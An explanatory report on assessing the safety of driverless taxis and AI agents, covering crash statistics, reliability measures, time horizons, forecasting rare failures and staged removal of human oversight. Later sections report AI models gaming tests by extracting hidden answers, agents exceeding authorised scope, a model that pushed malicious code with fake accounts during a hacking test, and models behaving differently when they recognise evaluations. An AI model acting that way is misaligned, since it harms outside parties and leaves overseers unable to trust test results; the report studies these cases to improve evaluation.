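A simulator is credible for a particular use if its predictions match real results in the situations that matter. Developers can replay recorded drives and check whether the simulated taxi detects and does the same things as the real one. They can also predict the results of new track tests before running them, which is a harder check because nobody can adjust the simulator to fit the results.

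Small errors in a simulation matter most where a near miss could become a crash. If a real taxi brakes 10% less hard than the simulated one, it needs about 1.4 metres more to stop from 30 miles an hour on a dry road. Any simulated near miss with less room than that would have been a collision on the road.

The rule of three also applies to simulators. If 100 track tests all agree with the simulator, it could still be wrong about up to 3% of such situations. A simulated crash rate of 1 in 100,000 would then deserve little trust, even if it came from a billion runs.

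Regulators are starting to ask for this kind of checking. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, describes a draft of the new UN rules. The draft would require manufacturers to combine simulation with track and road tests and to show that their simulation tools are credible. Authorities would judge whether the test environments were suitable and could ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

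### Counting near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so a developer can measure their rate sooner. Suppose human drivers in a city have one serious crash for every 1,000 near misses, and a self-driving taxi has one near miss every 100,000 miles. If the ratio is the same for the taxi, it will average one serious crash every 100 million miles. After 30 million miles, the developer would have about 300 near misses to count but would probably not have seen a serious crash.

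The ratio of crashes to near misses may well be different for self-driving taxis than for human drivers. A taxi that reacts in 0.2 seconds can brake later than a person and still stop, so fewer of its near misses may end in crashes. But if the taxi fails to detect a pedestrian, it will not brake, and its log may not include a near miss even if it passes within inches of them. A separate sensor or a review of the video can catch some of these cases. Developers can also check the ratio against minor crashes, which are frequent enough to count, but a ratio that holds for minor crashes may not hold for deaths.

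Near misses can also expose a fault before anyone gets hurt. Waymo found its school-bus fault by examining cases in which its cars had passed a stopped bus, none of which involved a collision. By then, cars running the software were already carrying passengers.

### Waymo's crash record

The largest body of evidence on driverless cars also comes from after deployment, so nobody could have used it to decide whether to let the first cars drive alone. In September, Waymo (2026) published results covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June.

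Waymo counts its crashes, regardless of fault, using the reports it must file with NHTSA. It compares them with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police, but not the rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes in which an airbag deploys.

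| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Luck could not plausibly explain a gap that large. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93% and those that injured cyclists by 86%, so people outside the vehicles benefit too.

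An independent study also found a clear advantage, though a smaller one on its broadest measure. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all counted crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

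Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that human drivers set too low a benchmark, and suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistency in which crashes count as reportable. Waymo agrees that a comparison with sober drivers would be valuable, but lacks the mileage figures to make one. It has stronger evidence that its results aren't simply due to having newer cars. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models with human drivers, almost the same as the 92% reduction compared with all human-driven cars.

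Waymo's injury figures are also lower because its cars often drive without a rider who could be hurt. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Empty cars cannot explain most of the improvement, though, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.

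The record is weaker evidence about conditions it leaves out. In July 2026, Waymo recalled software that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The comparison excludes freeways, so even a perfect score would not have ruled out this fault. According to IIHS, other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for their cars.

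Waymo's total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not show that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The rule of three requires a run without any deaths on unchanged software, and the benchmark must cover the same kinds of road. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and combines many software releases, and the national death rate includes freeways and rural roads. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

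Waymo's cars are still likely to have a lower death rate than human drivers. If one in ten serious crashes were fatal for both groups, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's cars fewer than one. But a larger share of Waymo's serious crashes could be fatal if its remaining faults are unusually dangerous, such as driving into a construction zone at speed.

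Waymo's driving record can serve as prior evidence about its next software release. The company says that good results on the road build confidence in the process it uses to approve each release. That confidence has limits, because the same process approved the release with the school-bus fault.

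## Measuring the reliability of AI agents

Developers of AI agents usually report an average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. This is less useful than the crashes per million miles that testers can count for a driverless taxi. A score of 80% means that the agent completed 80% of the tasks, often after a single attempt at each. A company can't learn from the score which tasks the agent will fail, whether it would fail the same ones again, or how much harm its failures would do.

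Suppose two agents each process 80% of a company's invoices correctly. Agent A gets all foreign-currency invoices, which make up a fifth of the total, wrong and the rest right. Agent B makes errors at random, with a one-in-five chance of getting any invoice wrong. The company could use Agent A by sending foreign-currency invoices to a clerk, but with Agent B, someone would have to check every invoice.

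### How errors compound

An agent's task usually takes many steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, and the task fails when any step fails, then:

chance of completing the task = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right completes a task of 1,000 dependent steps only about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) calculates that at 95% per step, the chance falls to 36% after 20 steps. To complete the 1,000-step task 99% of the time, an agent could make only about one mistake in 100,000 steps.

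This is too pessimistic if the agent can repair its mistakes. Suppose the database rejects nine in ten of the agent's wrong entries, and the agent then corrects them. The rate of lasting errors falls from 1 in 1,000 steps to 1 in 10,000, and the chance of completing the task rises to 90%. Recovery doesn't help with a step that nobody can undo, such as a payment to a fraudster's account.

The formula is also inaccurate when errors cluster. Suppose the agent misunderstands one task in 500 and gets half the steps in that task wrong, but otherwise makes no mistakes. It still gets 99.9% of steps right, and it completes 99.8% of its tasks. This success rate is far higher than pⁿ, although Alenezi calls pⁿ an upper bound because errors are often correlated and can cascade. A cascade increases the damage but doesn't lower the chance of an error-free run, because it begins only after an error has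 occurred.

The true figure can be lower than pⁿ if steps get harder as a task goes on, perhaps because the agent loses track of its instructions. If the error rate doubles halfway through the 1,000 steps, the chance of completing them all falls from 37% to 22%. Developers therefore can't rely on short tests to predict performance on long tasks. They have to test whole tasks as long as the ones the company will give the agent.

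### Succeeding every time

Repeating each task shows the difference between Agent A and Agent B. Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks, while pass@k is the chance that it succeeds on at least one.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 80% | 80% |
| All of 3 attempts | 80% | 0.8³ = 51% |
| All of 8 attempts | 80% | 0.8⁸ = 17% |
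| At least one of 8 attempts | 80% | 1 − 0.2⁸ = more than 99.99% |

Pass@k measures whether at least one of k attempts succeeds, which may be reasonable for a programmer who can try several versions and keep the one that works. For an agent that works overnight, nobody is there to pick the good attempt, so pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, is more relevant. Zhu and Cai report that on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, agents that sometimes completed a task were much less reliable when they had to complete it every time.

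Testers can estimate pass^k from a few runs. If an agent succeeds at a task in four of five runs, both runs succeed in six of the ten possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 60%.

### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues of Princeton University propose a fuller set of measures. They looked at how engineers judge reliability in aviation, nuclear power, cars and process plants, and found four recurring dimensions. They then defined 12 measures for AI agents, each running from 0 to 1, with higher scores better:

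| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2 × success rate − 1)² |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 − average difference between runs in the mix of actions |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities |
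| Robustness | Faults | Success rate when tools fail ÷ normal success rate, up to 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Success rate with altered data formats and tool interfaces ÷ normal success rate, up to 1 |
| Robustness | Wording | Success rate with reworded instructions ÷ normal success rate, up to 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
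| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², counting success as 1 and failure as 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity of violations, over the tasks that have any |

An agent that approves the same refund request on three runs out of five has an outcome consistency of (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. It would score 1 if it approved the request every time or refused it every time. Agent A therefore scores 1 and Agent B scores 0.36, despite their equal averages. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the measure means little without the success rate.

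Predictability matters especially when nobody is watching, because an agent that recognises doubtful cases can leave them for a clerk. Discrimination measures whether the agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. Agent B could state 80% confidence on every invoice and be perfectly calibrated, but the clerk still wouldn't know which invoices to check.

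The overall score is an average of three dimensions:

reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) ÷ 3

Consistency here gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources, and predictability is the Brier score alone. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this average and report it separately:

safety = 1 − chance of a violation × average severity of a violation

They do so because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average. This is sensible, but their severity weights partly recreate the problem. Low-, medium- and high-severity violations count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. In the earlier records-agent example, wiping a table cost 10,000 times as much as garbling one record. A company could keep the formula but use its own costs as weights.

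### Two years of small gains

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that involve searching the web and working with files. From τ-bench, they used 26 of the original 50 airline customer-service tasks and dropped the rest because other researchers had found errors in them.

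Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions, with deliberate randomness turned off where possible. The researchers also tried five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed data formats. Afterwards they asked each agent how confident it was, and used a language model to judge whether the agent had broken any rules.

Overall reliability improved only slightly in two years, although the newer models were much more accurate. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, perhaps because there are more ways to fail at GAIA's open-ended tasks.

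The dimensions improved unevenly:

- **Consistency** stayed low. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.
- **Robustness** was high against tool failures and changes of format, but many models still did worse when someone reworded the instructions.
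- **Predictability** improved in one respect. Recent models' confidence matched their average success rate better, but on GAIA they were no better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse.
- **Safety** improved noticeably, with fewer violations by recent models. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind, which is a concern for an agent that pays invoices.

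These results come from only two benchmarks, one of them very small, and each was tested with only one set of supporting software. They also predate the models that companies now use, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability guarantees reliability only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks. The objection that sufficiently capable models don't need a separate reliability measure still has some force below that point, since an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task would score 0.96 for outcome consistency. But that agent could still fail without warning, and its failures could include wiping a database table.

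Rabanser and colleagues also argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An inconsistent suggestion is annoying when a person reviews the agent's output before it takes effect, but it becomes a failure when nobody does. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant "yet an unacceptable autonomous ...".

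They suggest that companies set minimum scores before moving an agent from a trial to live work, but don't say what those scores should be. Their argument also relies on the reviewer catching most mistakes. The reviewers in the experiments described earlier missed between 24% and 86% of what they had to catch, so even a supervised agent may need to be more reliable than its developers assume.

### Time horizons

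The best-known measure of how much work AI agents can do is the 50% time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, not how long the agent takes.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

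This is remarkable progress, but it doesn't mean that a company can leave an agent alone for 27 hours, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes explicit. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people, and the test tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, unlike most office work. Agents also fail half of their attempts at tasks at the 50% horizon.

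A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks that are all as long as its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its pattern of failures was somewhere between Agent A's and Agent B's.

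An agent's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, shrinks quickly as the required rate rises. GPT-5's horizon fell to 25 minutes at 80% success, according to the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026, METR estimated its horizon at about 14.5 hours for 50% success but only about one hour for 80%.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. We can get a rough idea by extending the kind of curve METR fits, in which the odds of success depend on task length t and the 50% horizon h:

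odds of success = (h ÷ t)ᵇ

For GPT-5, h is 137 minutes. At 80% success, the odds are 4 to 1 and t is 25 minutes, which gives b ≈ 0.81. With this b, t is about 29 seconds at 99% success, where the odds are 99 to 1, and less than 2 seconds at 99.9%.

These last two figures are extrapolations, and the curve may not hold for such short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. But even if the 99% figure were ten times higher, it would still be far below the 50% horizon.

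The 50% horizons are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time hardly depends on the method used to estimate how long the tasks take humans. However, a systematic error in those estimates could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would change a 27-hour horizon to 62 or 12 hours. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

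Cheating can also distort the results. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. A company can't count such a run as evidence that the model would succeed at the company's own work, which will have no hidden answer to find.

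### Results on real work

Agents seem to do considerably worse on the tasks people give them in practice. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, a study of how its researchers use coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from the study that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. A manager could learn very little about either kind of work from an average of the two.

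*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's internal data with benchmark-based time horizons at 80% success. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These figures imply internal horizons of roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The comparison is rough, because Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from a general index of model ability instead of using METR measurements. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse. But the method alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, and a smaller study is consistent with it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI and found that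 none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Even realistic tasks may not reveal a failure that happens once in a million requests. By the 3/p rule, 1,000 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get more information from the same number of tests.

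Instead of recording whether each test prompt produced the bad behaviour, they estimate the probability p that it would. This resembles counting a taxi's near misses, since a prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm is informative even if the harm never occurs. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate p for each prompt, by running it many times or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful output.
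2. Convert each p to the score −ln(−ln p). On this scale, the highest score tends to rise by about the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.
3. Extend that straight line to the number of requests expected in use.

Suppose testers want to know whether any request will make the records agent delete records without permission. In batches of 100 prompts, the most dangerous one typically has a 1 in a million chance of doing so. In the full set of 1,000, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The forecast then runs as follows (the figures are invented):

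| Number of prompts | Highest score | Chance for the most dangerous prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −2.63 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million (forecast) | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

If testers had run each of the 1,000 prompts once, they would almost certainly have seen no deletion. Yet according to the forecast, at least one request among a million is likely to carry a serious risk.

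Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict when harmful behaviours would appear across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The behaviours included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking actions to gain power.

The forecast depends on a few extreme prompts, so small errors in their probabilities can change it a lot. It also requires the test prompts to resemble real requests. If deletions happen only when a record contains a certain phrase, and no test record contains it, the forecast will miss them. Testers can calculate the probability of a short text directly, but to estimate a 1 in a million chance in an agent task with hundreds of steps, they might have to run the whole task millions of times.

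### When the model recognises the test

All of these methods assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as it does at work. However, a language model may detect that the company records in a test look made up and respond differently.

Researchers call a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". This ability doesn't distort the results if the model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this property "evaluation invariance". Evaluation awareness seems to be increasing. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, its report on the model's safety tests, describes more signs of it than before.

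Anthropic looks for signs that a model is aware of being tested, both in its internal activity and in what it writes. According to cheema, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and that this influenced a real choice, in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

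If the model recognised 43% of tests at random and behaved perfectly in those, its true failure rate would be 1 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 1.75 times the measured rate, and an evaluator could correct for that. But recognition is probably not random, because tests that tempt a model to do something dangerous tend to look more contrived than ordinary work. If the model recognised all of those tests, it could get a perfect score whatever its true failure rate.

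A very good test result can be hard to interpret. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model goes beyond its authorised scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a rate of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards, and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The new model may well be much safer, but it would also score 0% if it recognised this kind of test.

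### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

A model can also do harm because it mistakes a real situation for a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public models were off.

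Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, though with so few runs the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. AISI (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

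AISI then recreated the situation in simulation to find out why the model had done this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also attacked in many situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In AISI's replays, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Other companies' models showed similar behaviour, though less of it.

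These findings undermine a common excuse for bad test results, that the model misbehaved only because it knew the situation wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that attacks whenever it believes the target is simulated will also attack a real target that it mistakes for a simulated one.

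Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models attacked less because they were better trained or because they recognised the test. Both explanations fit the test results, but they predict very different behaviour in use.

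### What evaluators have tried

Reading a model's internal activity, as Anthropic does, can reveal that the model recognises a test even when its output doesn't mention this. This method alone shows only how often the model recognises tests. To find out whether that recognition changes the failure rate, evaluators could suppress the internal signal and repeat the same tests.

Anthropic also tries to make it harmless for a model to recognize a test. In its written guidance, the company asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and to act as if the consequences may be real. Mythos 5's conduct suggests that such guidance does not always work, and checking whether it has worked is difficult because the model may recognize that test too.

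More realistic tests, such as giving the records agent a copy of the company's actual database instead of an invented one, should make it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested. But a model can also mistake a realistic test for reality more easily, so evaluators need to prevent its actions from having real effects. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests and has strengthened their isolation and monitoring. The same reasoning applies to agents at work, where limits on their authority hold whether or not the model believes the records are real.

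## Removing oversight in stages

Tests leave doubt about how an AI agent will behave at work, so a company may start with people checking everything it does and withdraw them gradually. In staged removal, the company judges the system's record under supervision against criteria set in advance and, if the record is good enough, reduces supervision for some actions or places. For a year, clerks might have to approve every change the records agent makes, then let it correct addresses without approval, and later make small payments. A taxi company might remove the safety driver, an employee who sits ready to take over, in one quiet suburb before doing so in the city centre.

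The 2026 Singapore Consensus, the July report by Bengio and colleagues, states in its principle on human oversight that greater autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default", and that developers should use an agent's demonstrated performance to decide when to relax approvals. The principle does not specify how good that performance has to be. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, describe four stages, from agents that only advise to agents that act alone within set policies. They also want demonstrated reliability to trigger each move to the next stage, but they have not tested the scheme on a working agent.

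### The case for earning autonomy

The case for staged removal depends on four claims:

1. The company can accurately measure how the system performs under supervision.
2. That performance predicts how the system will perform without supervision.
3. Each step puts little at risk.
4. The company can reverse a step that goes wrong.

If all four hold, the company can learn things from real work that no test could show beforehand. Small steps are most valuable when the original safety assessment may be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of badly wrong assessments.

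Strigini (2025) illustrates the effect of this doubt. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models crash at most once in 10 million flights, but the other 10% crash once in 100. The risk on the first flight of a new model is then:

0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

Nearly all of this 1 in 1,000 risk comes from the chance that the assessment was wrong. After 500 flights without a crash, the model is very unlikely to be one of the bad ones. The risk on the next flight falls to about 1 in 135,000, but the passengers on the early flights took the larger risk.

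In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) accept some of this early risk. They would allow deployment when a car's expected safety is acceptable but uncertain, as long as the developer can rely on feedback from the road to reduce the uncertainty quickly.

### Twenty interventions in a million actions

Suppose ten clerks supervise the records agent for a year. It makes one million changes, and they intervene 20 times. A manager might conclude that the agent would make 20 harmful changes per million if the clerks stopped supervising it.

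Chance alone makes that figure uncertain, since a count of 20 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 12 to 31. The clerks also add uncertainty, because they may have missed some harmful changes and blocked some harmless ones:

| What the clerks did | Harmful changes per million without them |
|---|---|
| Missed nothing, but blocked 12 harmless changes | 8 |
| Missed nothing and blocked only harmful changes | 20 |
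| Missed 1 harmful change in 4 | 27 |
| Missed 86%, like Anthropic's testers | 143 |

The highest estimate is 18 times the lowest, although the clerks intervened 20 times in every case.

The count also doesn't measure severity. If one intervention stopped the agent from wiping a table, which would have cost £500,000, and the other 19 saved £50 each, that one intervention saved more than 500 times as much as the rest combined. If the agent tries to wipe a table only once in 10 million changes, there is a 90% chance that the clerks saw no such attempt all year.

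A breakdown by type of action is more useful. Suppose the clerks intervened 15 times in 10,000 supplier merges, 5 times in 390,000 payments and never in 600,000 address corrections. Merges still need a clerk. For address corrections, the rule of three puts the rate of harmful changes below 1 in 200,000 if the clerks missed nothing, or below about 1 in 28,000 if they missed 86%. Because an old address is easy to restore, the company could reasonably stop requiring approval for these corrections first.

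### Why supervised performance can mislead

The 20 interventions are evidence of how the agent and the clerks perform together. When a clerk corrects a wrong supplier code, the agent doesn't copy it into hundreds of later records. Without a clerk the error could spread, so even a perfect count of initial errors would underestimate the damage an unsupervised agent could do.

People may also keep the system away from difficult work. For example, if a safety driver takes over before every awkward junction, there is little evidence of how the car would have handled them. The company may then remove the driver based on how the car performed on easier parts of the route.

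Improving a system can also make its supervisors worse at catching errors. Suppose interventions fall from 20 per million changes to 5. If the clerks still catch three errors in four, the agent's harmful changes have fallen from about 27 per million to 7. But if the clerks now catch fewer than one in five, the agent has not improved. Such a decline is plausible, since Anthropic's testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

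This also complicates forecasts based on the trend in interventions. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2019) extrapolates past trends in disengagements, which happen when a self-driving car's automation hands over control or its driver takes it. A falling trend could reflect better software, easier routes or less attentive drivers.

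Planting errors in the clerks' normal work can show which explanation is right. If the clerks catch 75 of 100 planted errors, the company can estimate that there were about 27 real errors, of which they caught 20. Rechecking a random sample of approved changes is a more direct test, but it takes more work because the sample must be large. Even if the clerks had missed 123 harmful changes in the million, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about one of them.

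### Replaying interventions

To find out what an intervention prevented, a developer can simulate what would have happened without it. For a taxi, this counterfactual replay works as follows:

1. Take the recorded positions and speeds of everything around the taxi up to the moment the safety driver took over.
2. Let the driving software continue from that moment in simulation.
3. Simulate how other road users would have responded.
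4. Record whether the taxi hits anything, and how hard.

In 2020, Waymo published results from 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all with a person behind the wheel. It reported 18 actual contacts with other vehicles, people or objects, plus 29 that its simulations predicted would have happened if the person had not taken over. Counting only the actual contacts would have left out more than 60% of the total.

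Replay is easier for the records agent. The company can restore a copy of the database from just before the intervention, disconnect the copy from the bank and let the agent finish the task. It should do this several times, because the agent may act differently on each run. If the clerks missed nothing and 12 of the 20 blocked changes are harmless in every run, the first row of the table is more accurate than the second.

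The result still depends on how accurate the simulation is. A simulated cyclist may brake when a real one would have swerved, and a copied database can't show whether a supplier would have noticed a wrong payment and returned it. Replay also covers only cases where someone intervened, so it can't reveal errors that nobody noticed.

### How far a clean record justifies going

After a period without accidents, a company has to decide how much more operation to allow. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate this with the conservative Bayesian inference described earlier. The assessor states how confident they are that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. The table shows how much further the system may run with about a 95% chance of no mishap:

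| Prior confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Further operation allowed, relative to mishap-free operation so far |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times |
| 82% | The same amount |
| 92% | 5 times |
| 93% | 10 times |

Suppose the company is 82% confident that the agent has no dangerous fault, and the agent has made 10,000 unsupervised changes without a mishap. The company can allow another 10,000, then another 20,000, doubling the total each time. Each step carries a risk of a mishap of up to about 5%. The risk over all the steps can't exceed 18%, because that is the chance that a dangerous fault exists.

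A growing fleet uses up its allowance sooner. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles in a restricted environment run for two years without a mishap. With 92% prior confidence, they could run for another 10 years. If the company instead adds 10 vehicles a month, the same allowance lasts about 10 months. If it adds three a month for the first year and 10 a month after that, the allowance lasts more than 15 months.

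The method requires the system and its use to stay the same, and a single mishap destroys the confidence built up so far. Bishop and colleagues consider it suitable for vehicles doing simple tasks in places such as mines, where a simple safety monitor could plausibly have no dangerous faults. For cars on public roads, they think it is useful mainly in the early period of deployment.

These conditions matter for staged removal because removing the supervisor changes how the system operates. The agent's million supervised changes cannot count as mishap-free operation when the clerks had to stop some of them. The calculation is therefore more useful for expanding unsupervised work than for deciding when to begin it.

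Moving to a new city or software version also weakens the evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises later methods that carry over some confidence when assessors have reason to think a change was an improvement. The benefit may be small. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao et al., 2020) describes a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death. Even if the assessor is 80% confident that the car is safer in a second city, in the worst case it needs another 69 million miles there to support a demanding safety claim with 95% confidence.

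### Who decides when to take the next step

#### Robotaxis

California issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one and offering them to the public. A company applies when it thinks its cars are ready, and the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether to grant the permit. The Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. Arizona, where Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, leaves much more of the decision to the company.

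Waymo's later crash record suggests that removing safety drivers one place at a time can work. But Cruise had also gone through California's permit process before the crash that led the state to suspend the company's driverless permits.

#### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has temporarily waived some of its rules so that an AI system from the company Doctronic can renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The system may not prescribe new drugs, change treatments or renew controlled substances. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

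The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

- **First 250 patients:** a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- **Next 1,000 patients:** physicians review every renewal afterwards.
- **After that:** they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The agreement lists benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. In a second trial, which covers psychiatric drugs and uses a system from the company Legion, the Utah Office of AI Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

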